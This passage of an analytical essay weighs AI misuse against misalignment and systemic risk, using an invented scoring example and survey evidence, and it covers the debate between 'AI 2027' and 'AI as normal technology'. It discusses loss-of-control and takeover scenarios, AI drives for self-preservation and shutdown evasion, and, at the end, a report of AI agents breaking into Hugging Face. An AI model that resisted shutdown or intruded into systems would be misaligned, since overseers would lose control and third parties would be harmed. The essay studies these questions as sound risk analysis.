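| Institutions adapt only when funded | 16 × 5% = 0.80 | 1 × 5% = 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Marginal risk | 8 × 5% = 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

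In the example, doubt about autonomous AI lowers the expected harm from misalignment by nine tenths but doesn't change the expected harm from misuse or systemic risks. Slow diffusion gives governments time to soften economic upheaval, but it reduces systemic harm by only a quarter because slow changes can still be large. Gradual growth gives people warning of both misuse and misalignment, though it helps less with misuse because attackers can keep a new method secret until they use it.

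If institutions adapt only when somebody funds them, extra money achieves more, so the share rises from 3% to 5%. It rises for both misuse and misalignment because, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue, hardening critical infrastructure protects against both. Counting only the marginal harm that AI adds then halves the estimate for misuse, because criminals would have done the other half without AI. The estimate for misalignment stays the same, because none of that harm could happen without AI.

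Misuse ends with the highest score, though its score is lower than at the start. It ranks first mainly because the five beliefs cut misalignment's score by more than 90%. Without marginal reasoning, misuse would lead by far more.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Small changes to the example put a different risk first:

| Change | Misuse | Misalignment | Systemic risk | First |
|---|---|---|---|---|
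| None | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.30 | Misuse |
| No doubt about autonomous AI | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | Misalignment |
| Effort removes 2% of systemic harm | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | Systemic risk |
| Institutions adapt without help | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.30 | Systemic risk |

A strategist who takes autonomous AI seriously can hold the other four beliefs and still put misalignment first. She starts with 20 units of harm from misalignment, which gradual growth halves to 10. Removing 5% of that gives a score of 0.50.

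If effort removes 2% of systemic harm instead of 1%, systemic risk ranks first by a wide margin. At 1.33% it ties for first, since 1.33% of 30 units is 0.40. The order of the top two therefore depends on a third of a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the effect of social policy that finely. There is also some reason to expect the higher figure. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say they should have been clearer that resilience matters for diffuse risks as well as catastrophic ones. If money helps hospitals adapt to hackers, it may also help schools and welfare offices adapt to AI.

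If institutions adapt without help, they prevent much of the harm from misuse themselves. In the last row, 6 units of harm remain instead of 16, and one more unit of effort removes only 3% of that harm. Misuse therefore scores 0.18 before marginal reasoning, which would halve the score again.

The example proves that the five beliefs don't entail a misuse-first strategy, because a strategist who expects effort to remove 2% of systemic harm can hold all five and put another risk first without contradiction. Its numbers are assumptions, so it can't show which case is closest to the truth. One assumption is that misuse and misalignment start out equally harmful, which nobody with the superintelligence view would accept.

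It also assumes that the strategist is certain of her beliefs. Suppose she is 90% confident in her doubt about autonomous AI. If she is right, misalignment carries 1 unit of harm, as before. If she is wrong, it carries 100, because people might never recover from losing control. The expected harm is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 100, or 10.9 units, and removing 5% of that scores about 0.55. Misalignment would then be her first priority, even though she thinks people will very probably never lose control of AI.

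Changing one belief at a time may also be unrealistic. Narayanan and Kapoor say in the guide that if they are wrong, they are more likely to be wrong wholesale than slightly wrong. For instance, an AI system that rapidly improved itself would be evidence against gradual growth and might also act on its own in dangerous ways. Removing both the belief in gradual growth and the doubt about autonomous AI gives misalignment a score of 1.00 and misuse 0.50, a much wider gap than removing only the doubt.

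The example applies marginal reasoning only to misuse, which is unfair unless the 40 units of systemic harm already exclude harm that would have happened without AI. Inequality and discrimination, like fraud, are much older than AI. If half of the remaining 30 units would have occurred anyway, systemic risk scores only 0.15. But a funder who pays for DNA screening can also count misuse harm that would have happened without AI, because screening also stops terrorists who never use AI. For her, the harm from misuse stays at 16 units and its score at 0.80.

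Scoring the three risks separately also hides measures that reduce more than one of them. *The AI Risk Spectrum* warns that misuse can enable misalignment and that systemic pressures can make individual failures worse. Suppose a programme to train security staff for public hospitals and welfare offices removed 3% of the harm from misuse and 1% of the systemic harm. With the final figures in the first table, it would score 0.24 + 0.30, or 0.54, which is more than the same effort would score on either risk alone. A strategist would do better to score each measure she could fund.

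### The objection to risk probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) reject this kind of calculation as a basis for public policy. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

A forecaster can count similar events in the past, as insurers do with car accidents. Forecasters have compared AI with the extinction of animal species and with the Industrial Revolution, but neither comparison helps estimate how likely anyone is to build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A forecaster can also work from a reliable model. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can extrapolate to large ones, but nobody has such a model of technological progress and government. Without similar past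 events or a reliable model, a forecaster can only ask people to trust her judgement.

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction vary widely. In late 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record of predicting events, put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the tournament's graph.

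A good forecasting record on other questions can't settle who is right. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never reports a probability below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, but such events are so rare that the mistake would barely affect her score. A 95% chance of identifying the better forecaster would require around a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule and around a trillion under another.

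A policy might demand a great deal of such estimates. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls for holding AI to a standard close to the one the physicist Arthur Compton set before the first atomic test, when he put the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. Compton's colleagues could calculate whether the test met his standard, but if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, nobody could do the same for AI.

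Their 2025 essay extends the objection from probabilities to the effects of policy. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can't reliably estimate those effects, or even tell whether a restriction on AI would raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. The share in the priority formula is therefore as doubtful as the harm. The formula's result also depends on values. Some people consider extinction almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives. If the figure for that loss is large enough, the formula puts misalignment first, however unlikely it is. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal happiness makes it rational to believe in God.

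This is a strong case against restricting people's freedom because of a risk estimate that nobody can justify. It applies less well to a private funder, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. They list reasons why forecasters might overestimate the risk, such as that people already worried about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it. They set aside reasons for underestimating it because governments would use high estimates to justify restrictions, so the people who make those estimates should bear the burden of proof. But a funder who pays for alignment research restricts nobody's freedom. When she divides a budget, an estimate that is too low can misdirect her money as badly as one that is too high.

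A funder who uses only well-supported numbers may also prioritise misuse merely because its harm is easier to estimate. Analysts can fit a trend to past deaths from terrorism. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that AI has caused far too few deaths to do the same, and that any trend would describe current systems rather than the future ones people fear. The lack of data makes harm from misalignment harder to estimate, but is not evidence that misalignment is less harmful.

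### An ordering without numbers

Part of the result holds without figures. If one risk threatens more harm than another, and effort reduces both equally well or the more harmful one better, the more harmful risk should get the next unit of effort. If effort works better on the less harmful risk, someone has to judge how large the differences are.

A strategist who holds the five beliefs and thinks institutions adapt only when funded will usually expect more harm from misuse than from misalignment. She also has no reason to think effort works better against misalignment, since many of the same defences protect against both. She can put misuse first without a calculation, but only if her doubt about autonomous AI is strong enough to offset how bad a loss of control could be.

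She can't compare misuse with systemic risk in the same way. If she agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, she thinks systemic harm is greater, but she may also think that a million dollars does more against hackers than against inequality. The first consideration favors systemic risk and the second favors misuse, and none of the five beliefs establishes which is stronger. The beliefs therefore support an incomplete ordering, with misuse above misalignment and either misuse or systemic risk at the top.

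Narayanan and Kapoor prefer robust policies, which help across a wide range of estimates of AI risk and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Better computer security easily meets this standard, since it stops human hackers whatever happens with AI. Protecting the free press meets it too, so this standard doesn't put misuse ahead of systemic risk either. Research on aligning superintelligent systems is much less robust, because it may achieve little if nobody ever builds such a system.

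One reader commented on their 2024 essay that, because the risk is uncertain, governments should also check that their policies would help if it is high. This is a fair addition, because judging a measure by whether it helps in most circumstances can undervalue one that is vital in a few. Fire insurance, for example, can be worth buying even though most houses never burn down.

### People who stress misuse without the five beliefs

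Some people stress misuse without holding all five beliefs, which suggests that the priority and the beliefs are separable. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, for example, reject several of the five beliefs. They fear that AI could help terrorists build biological weapons or attack power and water systems. They cite Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. The cult had limited expertise, and Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that a similar group with AI could do far more damage.

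They don't expect AI to improve gradually. They imagine a single system that does AI research at 100 times human speed, which a developer then copies 10,000 times. If this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of development would take a year. They consider loss of control "highly likely and the default" if people start such a process at full speed.

Hendrycks and colleagues also doubt that defenders can keep up. An engineered virus can spread before anyone develops a treatment, and some power and water systems go unpatched for years because operators can't switch them off or the software's maker has gone out of business. This doubt is a more direct reason than the five beliefs to expect that much misuse harm will remain. It also leads them to favour the nonproliferation measures that Toner criticised, while Narayanan and Kapoor would mostly strengthen the targets' defences.

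"Superintelligence Strategy" isn't strictly misuse-first, because it treats rival states and loss of control as threats alongside terrorism. Its best-known proposal is for states to deter one another from racing to superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that tries.

AI companies also focus heavily on misuse while taking rapid progress seriously. OpenAI tests whether its models give dangerous help with biology and hacking, and Anthropic has strengthened its safeguards against biological weapons while tracking how much of its own AI research Claude leads. These checks don't amount to a misuse-first strategy. A company may set a threshold for biology because it can test for that danger, even if it doesn't think that danger is the worst.

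Narayanan and Kapoor, conversely, hold most of the five beliefs but put systemic risks first. According to their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Derek Thompson accepts that AI will affect jobs slowly but is far more worried than they are about cyberattacks and biological weapons. These few cases can't show how common each combination is, but they show that thoughtful people can hold either the beliefs or the priority without the other.

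### Worrying about misuse because alignment works

*Misalignment or misuse?*, a 2025 paper by Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung, treats misuse as a serious concern but starts from almost the opposite assumptions. They assume a realistic chance that someone will soon build AGI, which they define as a goal-directed system that outperforms humans at virtually all intellectual work. They then describe a dilemma. A misaligned system may take control from humanity, because power is useful for almost any goal, but an aligned one does what its operators want, and some operators may want to dominate everyone else.

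Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that the second danger follows from how current alignment techniques work, not from the meaning of "alignment". Companies train models on human ratings of their answers to make them helpful, honest and harmless. The same method can make a model helpful to a criminal, and further training can cheaply remove the harmlessness. Without any alignment, a system would be too unpredictable for most people to misuse on a catastrophic scale. But they don't think alignment has to create this danger. A developer might align a system with the interests of everyone, leaving nobody outside the group it serves, or align it only partly, enough to prevent a takeover but not enough for it to carry out a dictator's long and complicated plans.

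This makes misuse more important as alignment research succeeds. It also exposes a weakness in the priority formula, which counts the harm that effort removes but not the harm it adds. The strategist who doesn't doubt autonomous AI gives misalignment a score of 0.50. If the alignment research she funds also raised the harm from misuse by 3% of its 8 units, she would have to subtract 0.24, leaving the research with a score of 0.26. It would then rank below both misuse and systemic risk, even though misalignment would still be the largest of the dangers she could reduce with equal success.

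Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest that doubt about autonomous AI could support work on misuse directly, as well as by making misalignment look less dangerous. An AGI with stable goals of its own might refuse to help a terrorist and be capable enough to resist his attempts to force it. A mere tool can't refuse in this way, so they think less autonomy would reduce the risk of misalignment but increase the risk of misuse. They limit this claim to very advanced systems. With weaker ones, more autonomy can make misuse worse, because an agent can carry out a criminal's orders without his help.

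They also argue for working on misuse because effort there is more likely to succeed. Whether people misuse AI depends on their motives, their access to it and how closely others watch them, and laws and institutions can change all of these. If a sufficiently powerful system with the goal of taking over is already outside human control, society can do little about it. In the example of the strategist with 90% confidence, misalignment came first because one more unit of effort removed 5% of a very large harm. That figure is far too high for defences outside the system if they would fail in exactly the case that makes the harm so large. At 1%, misalignment would score only 0.11. Research to prevent such a system from being built or released might still do better than those defences.

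Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make an exception for a gradual takeover, in which companies and governments hand over more and more decisions to AI. Social measures could still help there, as they could with misuse. The two therefore favour measures that reduce the risks of both misuse and misalignment, such as easing the race between developers, making companies liable for harm and requiring outside experts to assess a system before its release. A funder who chose these would not have to decide whether misuse or misalignment comes first, but would still have to compare these measures with spending on systemic harm.

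## Why the beliefs are held together

The five beliefs don't entail a misuse-first strategy, so if the same people tend to hold both, logic can't be the whole reason. It is also uncertain to what extent the same people do hold both. In a 1964 essay on the beliefs of ordinary voters, the political scientist Philip Converse used "constraint" to mean how well one can predict a person's other opinions from knowing one of them. For example, there is constraint between two of the beliefs here if knowing that someone expects AI to spread slowly helps a researcher guess what she thinks about open-weight models. Without such constraint, the beliefs may occur together mainly in the writings of people like Narayanan and Kapoor.

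No known survey covers both all five beliefs and which risk respondents would work on first. Two studies measure parts of this.

### What the surveys measure

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about two thirds of them academics. They rated nine statements on a five-point scale, and their opinions tended to fall into two groups. People who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could always turn off a system that behaved badly, and that others overstate catastrophic risks, and they wanted AGI sooner. People who saw AI as an "uncontrollable agent" expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control.

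The split is less sharp than these labels suggest. In the same survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43% agreed that they are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. Field calculated correlations between pairs of answers, which can show that two opinions go together but not that respondents form two distinct groups.

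The sample may also exaggerate the pattern. Only about 10% of the 1,090 people Field contacted replied, and most of the AI safety researchers came from a single fellowship, which also funded the work. These researchers' answers were far from everyone else's. On whether people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, they averaged 1.29 out of 5, compared with 2.93 for academics. In a small survey, a few people who share unusual views can produce much of the correlation.

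Field didn't ask about diffusion, institutions, open-weight models or misuse, so the survey mostly shows that opinions about autonomous AI are linked to one another. The free-text answers suggest that people who doubt AI will go rogue don't necessarily worry about criminals using it. One respondent thought the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways", which is closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's ranking of risks than to a misuse-first one.

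*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a study by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes closer to comparing misuse with misalignment. The institute brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about AI. For eight weeks in the spring of 2023, they read, made forecasts and argued with one another. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or an irrecoverable collapse by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

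The participants also estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 from three separate causes. These are the medians:

| Cause of extinction | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| People using AI to cause it | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| AI causing it intentionally | 0.02% | 12% |
| AI causing it unintentionally | 0.01% | 3% |

The sceptics rated misuse the most likely of the three causes of extinction, though only narrowly, while the worried experts rated it the least likely. But the sceptics' estimate of the chance of extinction through misuse was about a seventeenth of the worried experts'. Misuse ranked first for the sceptics because they thought the other two causes even less likely. The invented example in the previous section had the same pattern.

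The sceptics put the chance that misuse would cause a large fall in human wellbeing by 2100 at 4%, while the worried experts put it at 2%. A sceptic who cares about harms short of extinction could therefore have a direct reason to work on misuse.

Several of the five beliefs appear in the sceptics' reasoning. The sceptics argued that people take a long time to adopt new technology, that AI may remain more like a tool than an agent, and that people would respond to a growing threat. One participant, asked for the best sceptical arguments, wrote that dangers would become apparent before reaching critical levels, which is close to the belief that gradual growth gives warning. None of these reasons matches the belief about open-weight models.

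The organisers chose participants for their disagreements, so the study can't show how common this combination of beliefs is. It also dates from 2023. The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues has newer ratings, but a panel's average ranking of risks doesn't show whether the experts who expect slow diffusion are also the ones most worried about misuse.

### Whether the beliefs support one another

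People may hold these beliefs together because each one gives a reason to accept the others. If so, someone who gave up one belief should become less sure of the rest, and people should broadly agree about which way the evidence points.

Some of the links pass this test. For example, gradual growth gives institutions more time to adapt. Doubt about autonomous AI also helped keep the sceptics' estimates of catastrophe low in the forecasting study. Their median estimate was 1% if an evaluator concluded by 2030 that AI systems could plan how to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade shutdown, and 0.1% if no evaluator did.

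The link between slow diffusion and safety is much weaker. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how people would change their estimates of catastrophic risk if the world economy grew by more than 15% in any year before 2070, which would be hard to reconcile with slow diffusion. Ten participants said such growth would make them expect more danger, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Both groups of participants were divided. Some of those who expected less danger reasoned that people could get that much economic value from AI only if they had learned to control it. If people disagree about whether fast growth would be a sign of more danger or less, slow growth can't strongly support either view.

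This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's remark that their economic and safety arguments overlap little, and it helps explain how Derek Thompson can accept one set without the other. The belief in marginal risk is even more separate, since someone who expects AI to transform the economy next year could also judge open models by their marginal risk.

### One premise behind several beliefs

The beliefs might instead share a source, the assumption that AI resembles past technologies. Someone who thinks of electricity will expect AI to spread slowly. If she also thinks of the internet worms of the 2000s, she will expect institutions to adapt. And since no earlier machine had plans of its own, she will doubt that AI will have any. These conclusions don't have to support each other. If this explanation is right, people who reject the comparison with past technologies should reject several of the beliefs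 at once.

The two groups of forecasters started from different comparisons. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly. The worried experts started from the observation that the arrival of more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Each comparison suggests answers to many questions about AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor also describe their view as resting on one premise, their account of how technical advances lead to effects on society. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they say that anyone who shares this account subscribes to their thesis, even without agreeing about any specific effect.

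Holding a package of beliefs is suspicious if no common premise connects them. In *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, Joshi (2020) makes this argument about American politics. He cites a survey in which 406 people gave their opinions on nine issues, including abortion, gun control and the minimum wage. An opinion on one of these doesn't commit anyone to an opinion on most of the others, yet a single underlying factor accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

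A partisan who believes that her side is right about all nine questions must also believe that the other side is wrong about all nine. That is much worse than ignorance, because guessing on nine yes-or-no questions would get about half of them right. A physicist can dismiss the public's answers to a physics test because she knows more and because the public's mistakes are scattered. But the partisan's opponents agree with one another, so the partisan needs to explain why so many people would be reliably wrong about unrelated subjects.

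Joshi considers several explanations, such as differences in intelligence or in trust of experts, and finds that the evidence for them is poor or could favor either side. The most promising, in his view, is that one side has better moral instincts, but each side can claim this about itself. He thinks it more plausible that neither side is right about everything and that both hold many of their opinions for reasons unrelated to the evidence, so partisans should be less confident.

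The same challenge applies to anyone who accepts all five beliefs about AI and thinks the other camp is wrong about each of them. But Joshi allows an exception when the questions are related. An engineer who has the wrong figure for the moon's gravity will make a series of errors in planning a landing, and the wrong figure explains them all without any strange theory of her psychology. Similarly, a single mistake about how technology works could make proponents of the superintelligence view wrong about diffusion, institutions and autonomous AI together, or could make Narayanan and Kapoor wrong about all three.

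A shared premise makes it more reasonable to hold the whole package, but it also makes the package more fragile. Suppose that each of the five beliefs is 80% likely to be true:

| How the beliefs are related | Chance that all five are true | Chance that all five are false |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 33% | 0.03% |
| All depend entirely on one premise | 80% | 20% |

Someone whose beliefs all depend on one premise can be far more confident that they are all true than someone whose beliefs are unrelated. She also has to plan for a one-in-five chance that none of them are true, a possibility the other person can practically ignore. Real beliefs lie somewhere between these extremes.

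The reply from a shared premise only partly works for these five beliefs. The comparison with past technologies gives good support to slow diffusion and to the claim that institutions can adapt, since both have a long historical record. It gives some support to gradual growth but little to doubt about autonomous AI, because whether AI will be unlike earlier machines in this respect is the point in dispute. The belief about marginal risk doesn't need the comparison. A person who holds all five beliefs needs separate reasons for the last two, and if she has none, she should take Joshi's advice about them.

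### Whose evidence people trust

Narayanan and Kapoor offer another explanation in their original essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They say a worldview includes a vocabulary and ways of interpreting evidence as well as assumptions and predictions. Two people with the same standards of evidence could then reach the same conclusions on separate questions.

The best support for this explanation comes from the forecasting study. The sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Several reasoned that AI was unlikely to cause extinction because a long series of things would have to go wrong first. The worried experts argued that humanity's survival would require a long series of things to go right. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap. Even the best question the study found for bringing the two sides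 together by 2030 would be expected to close only about 5% of the gap.

The two groups also trusted different people. The worried experts said they would learn a great deal if several leading alignment researchers halved their estimates of the danger, while the median sceptic said he would learn nothing. For the sceptics, the most informative news would be that other superforecasters had become worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants were mostly treating a change of mind as a sign of new evidence, not simply following their friends. Either way, someone who relies on the same few people for her views on diffusion, institutions and autonomous AI will end up adopting their views as a package.

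Field suggests a simpler reason, that many sceptics haven't read AI safety research. Among people who knew about scalable oversight, a set of methods for supervising systems more capable than humans, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI. Among those who knew less about it, 41% did. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, so the difference doesn't show that reading changed anyone's mind.

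Other results suggest that ignorance isn't the main cause. Field had each respondent read one of four short passages, three of them warnings about powerful technology and the fourth a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions barely changed, and the differences between passages weren't statistically significant. A single passage is a weak test, but the sceptics in the forecasting study spent a median of 80 hours on it and hardly changed their views either.

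Standards of evidence are hard to separate from a shared premise, since someone who trusts historical comparisons will naturally assume that AI resembles past technologies. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, offers a method that could help. It analyses disagreements about AI risk on Lex Fridman's podcast by sorting the speakers' premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Agreeing on definitions should end a disagreement that is only about words, but not one about what causes what.

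### Political alliance

People can also pick up beliefs from their political allies. Converse thought that a few people assemble most belief systems and others learn from them which opinions go together. Some people may have learned from the 2024 campaign against California's SB 1047 that doubts about AI catastrophe go with support for open-weight models. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Open-source advocates feared that developers would become responsible for what strangers did with published weights. Technology companies objected to the burden and often preferred federal rules, while sceptics of catastrophic risk thought the bill addressed imaginary dangers. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

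These groups had different reasons for opposing the same bill, and working together could have led each to adopt some of the others' opinions. If that happened, the beliefs should be more correlated after 2024 than before, especially among people who follow AI policy. Nobody appears to have measured whether the correlation changed.

The alliance could at most have added the belief about open models to a group of beliefs that already existed. The forecasting sceptics were combining slow adoption, tool-like AI and an effective human response in the spring of 2023, before the bill was introduced. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues published their paper on marginal risk in February 2024, before most of the campaign.

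This explanation works even less well for a misuse-first priority. SB 1047 covered both attacks that people might carry out with a model's help and damage by a model acting with little human oversight. Someone who learned her opinions from the coalition against the bill would have learned to resist regulating models for either danger, and would have had no particular reason to put misuse first.

### Attempts to take the package apart

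If the beliefs are closely linked, compromise should be difficult. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their September 2025 guide that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and "AI 2027". They expect that if their view is wrong, it will be wrong as a whole. If so, averaging the two forecasts would give a future that neither side's reasoning supports.

The AI Futures Project, on the other side of the dispute, described it in similar terms. It called its biggest disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor "paradigmatic" and said its strongest reply was everything it had written. It then answered particular claims, but its appeal to its whole body of work suggests that it didn't expect to settle the dispute one belief at a time.

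At a workshop in July 2025, people from the two camps spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years, and were surprised to find none. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought together Narayanan, Kapoor and three "AI 2027" authors to write down what they agreed on. Asterisk published the result, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which lists eleven points.

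The most important agreement concerns "strong AGI", meaning systems that can learn, adapt, act on their own and coordinate at least as well as the best humans. Both sides accept that until such systems exist, AI will be a normal technology that works mostly as a tool and spreads gradually through the economy. They also accept that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the world will not be normal at all. On the "AI 2027" side, the three median estimates for when strong AGI will be developed were 2030, 2033 and 2035.

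Much of the apparent conflict between "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" is about when the normal-technology description stops being true. Kokotajlo and his colleagues, who wrote "AI 2027", can believe that diffusion is slow today and still expect superintelligence in the 2030s. They disagree with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about whether a company could build strong AGI in a laboratory. Narayanan and Kapoor think that building it would require long experience in the real world, which would limit the pace. This is good evidence that the beliefs are held together by a shared premise, since one disagreement about how AI develops accounts for different expectations about diffusion, control and institutions.

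The two sides also agree on more policies than their forecasts would suggest. They say that nobody has solved alignment, that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned, and that current systems shouldn't have autonomous control of anything critical. They support independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But Narayanan and Kapoor expect other methods of control to help even if alignment remains imperfect, while "AI 2027" predicts that those methods will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman.

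The statement in Asterisk shows that people with opposite forecasts can share several of the five beliefs for the next few years. It takes no position on open-weight models and doesn't compare misuse with misalignment, so it doesn't show whether sharing those beliefs would lead people to the same priorities.

Events have also undercut one of the agreed points, that AI wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods before strong AGI. Eight months after both sides agreed on this, OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan revised their views on controlling agents in response but kept the rest of their framework. For these two, at least, who are among the package's best-known defenders, it was possible to change one belief a good deal without giving up the others.
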